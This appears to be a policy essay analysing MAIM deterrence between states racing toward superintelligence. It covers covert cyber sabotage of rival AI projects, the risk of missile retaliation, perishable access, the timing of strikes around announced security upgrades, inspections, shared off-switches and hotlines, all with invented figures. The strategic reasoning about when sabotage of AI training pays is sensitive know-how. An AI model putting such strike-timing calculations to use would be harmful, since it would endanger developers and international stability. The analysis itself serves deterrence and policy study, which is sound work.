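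A state whose AI project had been sabotaged would probably be reluctant to bomb the rival's data centers in response. Its evidence might be incomplete, it has data centers of its own to lose, and bombing the rival's wouldn't bring back the lost training. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers it certain that some threshold exists below which subtle, limited or ambiguous attacks carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Nobody is likely to know in advance exactly where that threshold lies, including the government that would have to respond. That government could announce a precise line to make its threat more believable, but a rival could then safely go right up to the line, whereas a vaguer threat might keep it further away.

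Mueller also thinks that a threat to damage the saboteur's AI projects in return would probably not be enough to deter sabotage. A state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own projects in exchange for damage to a rival's more valuable ones. The victim would have to threaten something worse, and the saboteur would be less likely to believe that threat.

Secrecy can be a disadvantage for the saboteur too, because, as Mueller points out, attacks subtle enough to hide or deny may achieve less. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, counting each month of delay as a gain of 1 and a missile strike as a loss of 100.

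| Sabotage | Delay | Chance the victim identifies the saboteur | Chance it then launches missiles | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing a training run | 1 month | 10% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Ruining the run | 4 months | 40% | 5% | 2.0 |
| Wrecking power and cooling equipment | 8 months | 80% | 20% | −8.0 |

Because the victim has missiles, the state ruins the run instead of wrecking the equipment, as it otherwise would. On these numbers, premise 5 is right about sabotage that delays the rival by a few months or less, but wrong about the most damaging kind. The six-month delay in Delaney's version of MAIM may be more than a state can cause without serious risk of a physical response. The state could try to reach six months through several smaller attacks, but a victim that connected them might respond to their combined effect.

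Hendrycks and Khoja offer the American power grid as evidence that vague threats can deter. US generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody has said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the grid. But a national blackout would be obvious within seconds and might kill people, while a failed training run can look like bad luck. Rivals may also have left the grid alone because a peacetime blackout would gain them very little.

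### Threats that have to stay secret

MAIM relies on a second threat, made in the opposite direction. A state threatens to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project so that the rival will abandon it, and this works only if the rival believes the state can carry out the sabotage.

Gartzke and Lindsay explain why cyber access is difficult to use as a threat, and conclude that cyber operations are "far better suited for winning than warning". Most military plans work less well once the enemy knows about them. Japan could not have warned the United States that it was able to attack Pearl Harbor, because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet. Nuclear weapons are an exception because knowing about a missile does little to help anyone stop it, so Soviet leaders could parade theirs through Red Square. Cyber access is the opposite extreme, since a threat detailed enough to be convincing also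 reveals what the target needs to repair, while a vague one looks like a bluff.

Suppose a developer would drop a risky project if it thought the chance of successful sabotage was above one third. A foreign state's hidden access makes the true chance 60 percent, but the developer believes it is 10 percent and goes ahead. A threat the developer doesn't know about can't deter it, so the state has to sabotage the project or let it continue. If the state proves it has access, the developer removes that access, and the true chance may fall to 10 percent. Access that the developer can easily remove is therefore more useful for a surprise attack than for deterrence, even when the state would have preferred to deter.

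There are exceptions. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some general deterrence from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Snowden's leaks, though it wanted neither. A state can also reveal access that the victim can't remove in time, such as an implant in hard-to-reach hardware. If replacing the hardware takes three months and the training run ends in two, the threat could work for the whole run. Once the rival had replaced the hardware, though, it might still go back on any promise it had made.

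Even a believable cyber threat may have limited influence. In a game described in War on the Rocks, cyber threats were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change course. The researchers attributed this to how players perceived cyber threats rather than to doubts about whether the other side could carry them out.

### Giving up one capability to make the rest credible

*Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) proposes a partial solution for states with large arsenals. The state privately tells its rival's leaders what it wants and shows them a vulnerability in their systems that they didn't know about. The rival can repair that flaw, but now has reason to believe that others like it exist. The state has also shown resolve by giving up something valuable, and its choice of flaw can indicate how much it cares about the dispute. Because this happens in private,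 the rival's leaders can give way without public humiliation.

Revealing a flaw is a credible signal because a state with a large arsenal loses less by doing so. Suppose the rival thinks the state has a 30 percent chance of having a large arsenal. If states with large arsenals would reveal a flaw half the time and states with small ones 10 percent of the time, the disclosure should raise the rival's estimate to about 68 percent.

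An intelligence service that expects next month's rebuild to remove its foothold could reveal the foothold to the rival government instead of using it for sabotage. It would give up little, because it was about to lose the access anyway, and the disclosure would serve as a warning. A state under pressure to use its access before losing it would therefore have an alternative to attack. But the rival knows when its own rebuild is due, and may conclude that the service gave up something almost worthless.

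Neuman and Poznansky also acknowledge that revealing one flaw may expose other operations that rely on it, and that the rival may misunderstand the message. In a tense period, the rival could easily take proof of an intrusion as a sign of a coming attack. They also expect cyber threats to win only modest concessions, since the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout. A government that thought superintelligence would decide its future might be just as unwilling to give up an AI project. The rival also wants to know whether the state can reach its training cluster and do lasting damage there, but a zero-day in common software proves only that the state can find flaws.

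AI could reduce what a state loses by disclosing a cyber capability. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone*, argue that the need for secrecy assumes a limited stock of capabilities. A state whose AI constantly found new flaws and new routes could reveal any one of them without weakening its overall threat. Its ability to replace what it reveals would deter the rival, so high replenishment would be useful for signaling. However, the state would have to replace whole routes into a well-defended developer while the rival's AI was closing them.

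### Whether MAIM needs retaliation or attribution

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubted that a credible threat would deter. A developer that halts its project loses about as much as it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to escape. Suppose success is worth 10, halting is worth 0, and being sabotaged is worth -2 because of the wasted effort. The developer should then continue unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 83 percent.

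Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping all work on superintelligence. They would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all fully automated AI research. A developer is easier to deter when it can switch to a safer method. If that method is worth 6, a 33 percent chance of sabotage is enough to make the developer switch, but the three-step operation in the earlier example had only a 6 percent chance of success.

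Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker in most respects. A nuclear attack is easy to see and trace, and the victim's reply is almost certain to do terrible damage. An AI project has no equally clear red line. Its owners can rebuild a damaged data center or move the training elsewhere, and an attacker's AI could imitate another country's methods to mislead investigators. The threat of a military response, or a low chance of success, might also deter a state from sabotage.

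Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a dangerous project before its owner can use it, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The risk of sabotage can discourage a developer even if the threatening state lacks forces that can survive a first strike and the developer doesn't know who would sabotage the project.

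The answer is right that a company deciding whether to start a risky training run can fear sabotage without knowing which country would be responsible. But attribution still matters to the saboteur, because a government that expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear missiles in retaliation. Better attribution would make governments more afraid to commit sabotage, which would weaken MAIM's threat. If attribution remains poor, the threat is easier to carry out, and physical vulnerability does little to restrain sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's defense of MAIM therefore supports premise 5.

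Anonymity also interferes with another part of their plan. They write that early sabotage can itself serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer that blames a software bug for its failed run won't receive that warning. If the saboteur sends an explanation, it gives up much of its secrecy, because only a few governments would both want to stop the project and be able to interfere with it.

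By the definitions used here, most of what Hendrycks and Khoja call preemption is prevention. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't. Iran is also a poor model for two great powers, since it could do much less damage to the United States in retaliation than China could.

More importantly, their answer gives up the features that let nuclear states wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this with a formula for the smallest gain that would justify a nuclear first strike:

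V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, D is the cost of nuclear war and I is the cost of acting. If I is 1 and D is 100, a state with a 90 percent chance should strike for any gain above about 12. With a 10 percent chance, the gain would have to exceed 910. Forces that can survive an attack therefore make waiting safe. The paper finds no equivalent in a race to AGI, because it assumes that a winner that controls its AI will dominate the loser in every domain, leaving the loser no means to retaliate.

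If that assumption is right, MAIM is unstable even if it is called preemption, because each state has to act before the other succeeds, and secure retaliation can't make up for a late decision. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They write that rational states cannot avoid escalation without cooperative measures, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. Their case for stability depends on the measures MAIM would add to preemption, such as agreed red lines, verification and a known order of escalation (the MAIM ladder).

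Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive AGI, because nobody could fully test a plan to disarm a nuclear power, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep important systems off the network. A state that lost the race could then still deter an invasion, so it would have much less reason to sabotage its rival before the race ended. Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. Even if Fearon is right, a government that disagreed with him might still attack.

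### Cyberattacks with the effects of missiles

The stability–instability paradox rests on the assumption that cyberattacks are much less serious than missile strikes. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI is closing this gap. Victims can usually reverse the damage from a cyberattack, but if AI-run attacks come faster than victims can recover, the damage becomes permanent in practice. The researchers propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery.

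Suppose an attack stops a training cluster every ten days and the developer needs four days to restart it. The cluster works six days in ten, so a 100-day run takes about 167 days. If attacks come every five days, the cluster works one day in five and the run takes 500 days. If the developer's own AI then cuts the restart to one day, the run takes 125 days, even with attacks every five days. Bahrami and colleagues recognize that AI also helps defenders, but expect attackers to keep the advantage for now, partly because they don't have to follow compliance and procurement rules.

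Their strongest examples are operations against Iran that they attribute to Israel. In October 2021, an attack disabled about 80 percent of Iran's more than 4,300 gas stations. In December 2023, after Iran had two years to improve its defenses, another attack disabled about 70 percent. Between those attacks, hackers used a steel mill's own cameras to check that nobody was nearby, then carried out a cyberattack that spilled molten metal and started a fire.

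The gas station attacks are good evidence that a capable state can keep or regain access to a target that knows it is in danger. They are weaker evidence about AI, because Bahrami and colleagues largely infer its role from the difficulty of maintaining so much access by hand. The researchers found no complete public example of an AI-enabled strategic cyber campaign. They also observe that cyberattacks have affected the battlefield only when the attacker was much stronger than the victim, and neither China nor the United States is much stronger than the other.

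If the technology develops as forecast, states' vulnerability to physical attack would restrain the most powerful cyberattacks more than it does today. Nobody could mistake a cluster that stops every five days for bad luck, and very few states could be responsible. The victim might also judge the campaign by its effects. In 2022, the United States declined to promise that it would never use nuclear weapons first, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear capabilities that could do "strategic-level damage". A saboteur who thought of the campaign as merely a cyber operation could cross the victim's threshold for retaliation without realizing it.

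### Sabotage discovered during a military crisis

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Covert sabotage could add to that risk even if it began when tensions were much lower.

Suppose a Chinese intelligence service has been secretly sabotaging an American developer's work for two years, with a 2 percent chance of discovery each month. A crisis over Taiwan then begins, the developer searches its networks, and the chance of discovery rises to 50 percent for that month. The developer has about a 38 percent chance of finding the sabotage during the two calm years, and about a 31 percent chance of first finding it in the single month of crisis. Discovery is therefore especially likely when both governments are most afraid of war.

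American officials would then have to decide whether they had found an old campaign against an AI company or the first move in a war. Gartzke and Lindsay consider a similar problem for intrusions into nuclear command networks. If the victim finds an intrusion but can't remove it, the attacker may briefly be able to extract concessions, or the victim may feel it has to use its weapons before it loses them. If the victim finds and removes the intrusion, the military balance is restored, but the victim has learned something about the attacker's intentions, and the crisis can still get worse. A false alarm can have the same effect.

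A sabotaged training run is less urgent than a sabotaged nuclear command network, because nobody needs the finished model to fight that week and the developer can disconnect the cluster and wait. The greater danger is that officials will wonder whether the same intelligence service is also inside military networks, and they may have no quick way to find out. Identifying the culprit would be easier than in peacetime, since the crisis means officials would already have a suspect. A third country could also use this to have its own sabotage blamed on China.

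Physical retaliation is more likely in these conditions, with forces already on alert and war plans under discussion. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan either side might attack the other's AI sector to weaken it or force concessions, whatever it thought about AGI. Suppose the crisis raises the chance of being identified after ruining a run from 40 percent, the figure in the earlier table, to 70 percent, and the chance of a missile strike after identification from 5 to 20 percent. The net value of the sabotage then falls from 2 to −10. A government that foresees this should avoid ruining the run if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance of facing those conditions. The threat of missiles can therefore deter sabotage in peacetime, but only by governments that consider how a later crisis would change the risks.

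### After covert sabotage fails

Suppose instead that a state sabotages its rival's training run and the developer restores a clean checkpoint within a week. The developer rebuilds its network, the state loses its access, and the project continues. The state can accept this, spend months trying to get back in, or consider a physical attack.

The next table compares these choices by their expected losses. It assumes that the state would lose 100 if the rival succeeded. Sabotage halves the chance of success and adds a loss of 2, while a missile strike cuts the chance by three quarters but adds a loss of 60 from the rival's retaliation.

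| Chance that the rival succeeds if left alone | Do nothing | Sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 32 | 75 |
| 85% | 85 | 44.5 | 81.3 |

Sabotage is the best choice in both rows while the state has access. Without access, a state that thinks its rival has a 60 percent chance of success does nothing, but one that thinks the chance is 85 percent launches missiles. The same is true if an ordinary patch ends the access before the state acts. Perishable access can therefore increase the risk of physical attack, because losing it removes the option a frightened government would have preferred.

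*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect failed sabotage to lead to more serious action. In their view, a rival that continues its project and strengthens its defenses after several lesser attacks has confirmed its belligerent intentions, and other states could then justifiably consider "sober next steps".

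However, missiles may not solve the state's problem either. If the rival has so many data centers that a strike would reduce the rival's chance of success by only a quarter, the expected loss from striking in the second row rises to about 124, and the state is better off doing nothing. The state may also have other options. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, a MAIM co-author suggested that stealing a rival's model weights is arguably a form of maiming too, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would be much less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

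Iran's nuclear program is the closest historical case. After the discovery of Stuxnet, the United States and its partners turned to sanctions and negotiation, which produced the 2015 nuclear agreement. Israel and the United States did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until June 2025, seven years after the United States left the agreement. A government racing a rival toward superintelligence might believe it had only months, which would leave much less time for sanctions or talks to work.

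## What hardening, transparency and restraint do to the pressure

Governments and developers could try to weaken these incentives before a crisis begins, though most remedies can also make something else worse. Each remedy changes a different factor: persistence (P), stealth (S), replenishment (R), the gain from sabotage, or the fear that the rival will act.

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | How it can backfire |
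|---|---|---|
| Hardening networks | Lowers P, S and R | The rival learns that its access will soon end |
| Deliberate vulnerability | Keeps P and S high | Thieves and third parties can get in too |
| Resilience | Lowers the gain from sabotage | A project that can't be stopped may frighten the rival more |
| Inspections and off-switches | Reduce the need for secret access | Inspectors learn secrets, and the host can withdraw |
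| Hotlines and pledges | Lower the fear of attack | Neither side can easily check what the other says |

### An upgrade the rival can see coming

Axelrod and Iliev note that persistence (P) and stealth (S) both depend on the target's capability and vigilance as well as the attacker's tools. If a developer's security upgrade cuts monthly P from 0.98 to 0.85, the average life of a foreign state's access falls from 50 months to less than seven. If a state that has lost access has a 10 percent chance each month of regaining it, the upgrade reduces the share of time it has access from about 85 percent to 43 percent.

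The danger comes during the transition. Suppose the upgrade takes a year, the developer announces it in advance, and P falls in equal monthly steps. Sabotage is worth 10 today, and its value grows by 5 percent a month as the project advances. Before the announcement, P was 0.98, so each month of waiting multiplied the expected value of a single strike by 0.98 × 1.05, or 1.029, and the state did better to wait. Once P falls below 1/1.05, or about 0.952, waiting is no longer worthwhile.

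The table compares this gradual upgrade with a sudden one, in which the developer prepares for a year and makes all the changes at the end of month 12.

| Date of strike | Chance access still works, gradual | Expected value, gradual | Chance access still works, sudden | Expected value, sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 10.0 |
| Month 2 | 93% | 10.2 | 96% | 10.6 |
| Month 6 | 70% | 9.4 | 89% | 11.9 |
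| Month 12 | 32% | 5.7 | 78% | 14.1 |
| Month 15 | 19% | 4.1 | 48% | 10.0 |

With the gradual upgrade, the best time to strike is month 2, when the developer has hardly begun upgrading. The pressure on a state that hesitates keeps growing, because waiting another month reduces the expected value by about 0.5 percent in month 3 and nearly 11 percent in month 12. By month 12, though, the state has only a one in three chance of still having access. The developer should therefore worry most about the first few months, when its defenses have barely improved and its rival already knows the upgrade is coming.

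The best date also depends on how fast the value of sabotage is growing. If it grows 10 percent a month, the best date is month 6, and at 15 percent, the best date is month 10. Above about 18 percent, the state does better to keep waiting even after the upgrade.

With the sudden upgrade, month 12 is the best time to strike for any growth rate between about 2 and 18 percent, so several rivals might all plan to strike in the same few weeks. Governments would have most of a year to negotiate first, but if they failed, a strike would be worth 41 percent more than at the start.

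A quiet upgrade avoids this pressure, because a state that doesn't know its access is about to end has no reason to hurry. But the state may be reading the developer's email, so the developer would have to plan the work on separate machines, involve few people, and finish quickly. That may be possible for new credentials and rebuilt servers, but hardly for a new data center.

The order of the work matters too. An upgrade may help the developer recover from sabotage, which reduces the gain from a strike. If this halves the gain gradually over the year, the gain shrinks by 5.6 percent a month. That more than cancels the 5 percent growth, so the state would do best to strike at once. A developer that locked away clean copies of its model and code within a week would remove much of the gain before its rival could respond, and could then take longer over the rest of the upgrade.

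In practice, an announced upgrade might set off a rush of break-ins rather than sabotage, as happened shortly before Microsoft patched Exchange.

### Leaving projects vulnerable on purpose

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise states not to fortify their AI projects, since MAIM works only if rivals can disable those projects. Delaney lists a similar option for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence: not pursuing security level 5, the top of a five-level scale, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Rivals could then see more of what the project was doing and mount more effective cyberattacks, so they would be less likely to resort to missiles. He also suggests building data centers in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people.

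If a developer chose not to improve its security, that would ease a rival's pressure to sabotage it early only if the rival's access lasted. The developer would still receive patches for its operating systems and network equipment, and ordinary maintenance would still remove footholds. It may also decide to improve its security later, or plan to lock its networks down in a crisis. A rival that expected such a lockdown would feel pressure to use its access during the crisis, when sabotage would be most dangerous.

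Any weakness that a developer leaves open for its main rival is also open to everyone else. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a competent adversary could easily steal sensitive intellectual property from American AI labs and compromise a national project. Suppose five other groups each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of finding such a weakness. The chance that at least one finds it in a given year is about 23 percent. If one of them sabotaged the project, the main rival would be the obvious suspect.

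Theft has a mixed effect. A state that can steal the leader's models has less to fear from falling behind, so it gains less from sabotage. But criminals or a third country could steal them too, and no government could count on the thieves to keep them secure.

A developer could forgo the highest security level and still try to stop criminals and weaker states, accepting that the strongest intelligence services will get in. This is hard to do because AI gives weaker groups abilities that only strong states used to have. Physical protection raises the same problem. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes data centers as increasingly valuable targets for physical attack by individuals and groups as well as states.

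Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues treats deliberate vulnerability as a form of reassurance. It works only if rivals believe they could inflict enough harm to deter the vulnerable state from misbehaving. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily arrange this, because its AI industry is large, has a lot of redundancy and belongs mostly to private companies. A state that reassures rivals this way gives up some protection, so it has to choose how much of each it wants.

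*To MAIM or Not to MAIM* instead favors making AI systems harder to disable. Mueller's analysis adds that this may not deter an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying, even when the chance of success is tiny. Defenders therefore need to make failure damaging to the attacker as well as likely. Better attribution would do that by making it possible to punish a saboteur for trying.

### Making sabotage less useful and setbacks less frightening

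Resilience can mean that a state's own AI project recovers quickly from an attack, or that the state could cope if its rival's project succeeded, and the two affect the rival differently. A project that recovers quickly is a poor target for sabotage, but it is more likely to succeed, which may frighten the rival into more drastic action. In the earlier comparison of sabotage and missile strikes, a state without cyber access launched missiles when it put its rival's chance of success at 85 percent.

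Resilience to a rival's success reduces the fear that motivates an attack. The state in the example expected to lose 100 if its rival succeeded. If better defenses reduced that loss to 90, then at an 85 percent chance of success, its expected loss would be 76.5 from doing nothing and 79.1 from a missile strike, so it would no longer launch missiles. Covert sabotage is much harder to discourage. If carrying it out still meant a loss of only 2, sabotage would remain better than doing nothing until the loss from the rival's success fell below about 5. If better attribution raised the loss from carrying out sabotage to 20, the state would hold back once the loss from the rival's success was below about 47. The figures are invented, but in general a modest reduction in fear will first rule out the kind of attack that brings the attacker the greatest losses, and leave those that bring small ones.

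*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) combines the two kinds of resilience. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities as these change. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes and to keep American leaders' options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

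Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, then add further confidence-building measures based on those promises. Each would also need good intelligence, both to track the other's progress and to attribute attacks, and enough investment in AI to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities, as well as much stronger cybersecurity across society and preparations for running essential services during a disruption.

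Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. His plan also depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. If he is right, a state that loses its foothold this year can wait for another. But if one breakthrough could decide the contest, the promises he proposes would be harder to keep just when they mattered most, and he acknowledges that such a threshold could change both governments' calculations.

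Dispersing and hardening facilities takes time, so his plan could open the same window for attack as any other announced upgrade. The promises would have to come first and hold until the work was finished. Delaney similarly argues that moving AI development into hardened underground data centers would take so much time, effort and money that China might catch up in the meantime.

Companies may resist paying for resilience that mainly benefits international stability. Mueller expects a powerful private sector to object to the loss of efficiency. RAND gives companies a self-interested reason to accept that loss. It describes AI competition as a "pentathlon" of five races, and the ability to manage AI risks and recover from incidents could become a competitive advantage in all five.

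Governments could also reduce fear by changing what they say about AI. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military and coercive power to an insecure rival. But he thinks the US government has little influence on how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that want to attract investors.

### Inspections and shared off-switches

A state with lasting, lawful ways to watch and stop a rival's project would have less need for a secret foothold. To judge whether such arrangements could support deterrence, it helps to start with the seven conditions in MIRI's analysis of MAIM:

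1. The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor that line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It has a credible ability to carry out its threat.
5. It has a credible will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival's decisions respond to costs and benefits.

A single foothold may serve both conditions 2 and 4 by letting a state watch the project and sabotage it. One network rebuild can therefore leave the state unable to see whether its rival has crossed the line or to respond if it has, and the state may then assume the worst.

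Even permanent access might not satisfy condition 4. In two series of tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed the work, but MIRI had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt it. The sample is small, but it fits the earlier finding that delay is easier to cause than lasting failure.

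MIRI also finds a circular argument in MAIM's plan for inspections. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But the threat is supposed to be a response to a rival crossing a red line, and the state may need inspections to tell whether the rival has crossed it. The state could instead threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but the rival would probably resist this as blackmail.

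MIRI prefers to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Chip factories and large data centers are easier to observe than a change in how a company uses its AI systems for research. A state could also count chips and measure electricity use without reading the company's code. But governments would hold back some useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and the line would have to move over time. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving, so a developer may eventually cross a dangerous threshold with an amount of computing power that once seemed safe.

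Inspectors would have to see much more to learn what a model can do. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and checking compliance would expose valuable secrets. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors with access to a leading AI model's algorithms and training data could learn about both the economy and the military, as well as how to sabotage the model. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree on distinct hardware or technical markers for military AI. These would help rivals recognize weapons, but not judge how close a civilian lab was to superintelligence.

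Despite these problems, inspections have one advantage over footholds. A state that loses a foothold often can't tell why, but expelling inspectors is a public act with an obvious meaning. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. Other governments knew at once that inspectors could no longer monitor the program, although knowing this did not stop the program.

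Better observation would also prevent some of the mistaken sabotage that AI Frontiers warns about. Delaney recommends research on verification whether or not one favors MAIM, because each side has a reason to break an agreement first if it isn't confident that the other is complying.

A jointly held off-switch would go further and let a foreign government stop a computing cluster. If both governments had to approve a shutdown, the country that owned the cluster could refuse. If either could act alone, each would have a lasting substitute for covert sabotage, but might use it to get ahead. The two countries could address this by connecting their clusters so that the switch always stopped both.

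In the toy game of two saboteurs, stopping the rival was worth 3 and being stopped was worth −5. Using a connected switch would be worth −2, the same as striking when the victim's access is certain to survive. Neither state would use it merely to get ahead, and neither would need to rush. But in the earlier example of a state that was behind, stopping the leader was worth 5 and losing its own weaker project was worth only −2. That state would gain 3 by using the switch, so the leader would probably refuse to install one.

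The host country also controls the building, the power supply and the machines. If its engineers could bypass the switch in an afternoon, the foreign government's access would still be perishable. Sensors could report tampering, but the warning would be useful only if the foreign government had some other way to respond. The switch would cover only clusters that the host had declared, so the arrangement would fail MIRI's first condition if the host had a large enough secret cluster. A third party that broke into the system could stop both countries' work at once.

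### Hotlines and promises about destructive code

Crisis communication can reduce the fear of attack, but it leaves the access itself unchanged. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a central danger of both AI and nuclear deterrence is that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". President John F. Kennedy made that remark in October 1962, after an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. An intelligence unit that carried on with an old sabotage plan during negotiations over AI could cause similar alarm. Its government could use a hotline to explain the mistake and help repair the damage.

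The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a direct line for cyber incidents, which the Obama administration used in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Such lines are useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

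A government planning an attack would deny it just as firmly as an innocent one, so a bare denial should change little. Details the other side can check, such as the name of the unit responsible or the location of its remaining footholds, are more persuasive. Revealing those locations would also end the access, which a government planning an attack would want to keep, so the message becomes more believable.

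If a defender tells its rival about a routine security search of its own networks beforehand, that might keep the rival from misreading the search, but it would also reveal exactly when the rival's access will end. It may be safer to replace the credentials and isolate the training cluster first, then explain why immediately afterwards.

States could also promise not to place destructive code in each other's AI facilities while continuing to spy. But spies and saboteurs can use the same foothold. An intruder with permission to change files could wait to install destructive code until just before an attack, so a search that found none would offer little assurance against sabotage.

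A promise about which systems to avoid would be easier to check. States might agree to stay out of power and cooling controls and systems that can alter training code, while tacitly accepting some spying on email. In the earlier example, a government thought there was a 20 percent chance that its rival was planning sabotage, and a rival planning sabotage was certain to have a foothold in the system where the government found one. If, under the agreement, a rival that was only spying had a 5 percent chance of having a foothold there, finding one should raise the government's estimate of the chance of sabotage to 83 percent.

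An agreement to stay out of certain systems makes violations easier to interpret, but also more dangerous. If a spy entered a forbidden system by mistake and was discovered, the discovery could set off a crisis that it would not have caused before the agreement. Many AI developers also keep engineers' messages, code and controls on connected networks, so an intruder could move from a system where spying is tolerated to a forbidden one without breaking in again. Developers would need to separate those systems for the agreement to mean much, and to do it quickly to avoid giving rivals another deadline for using their access.
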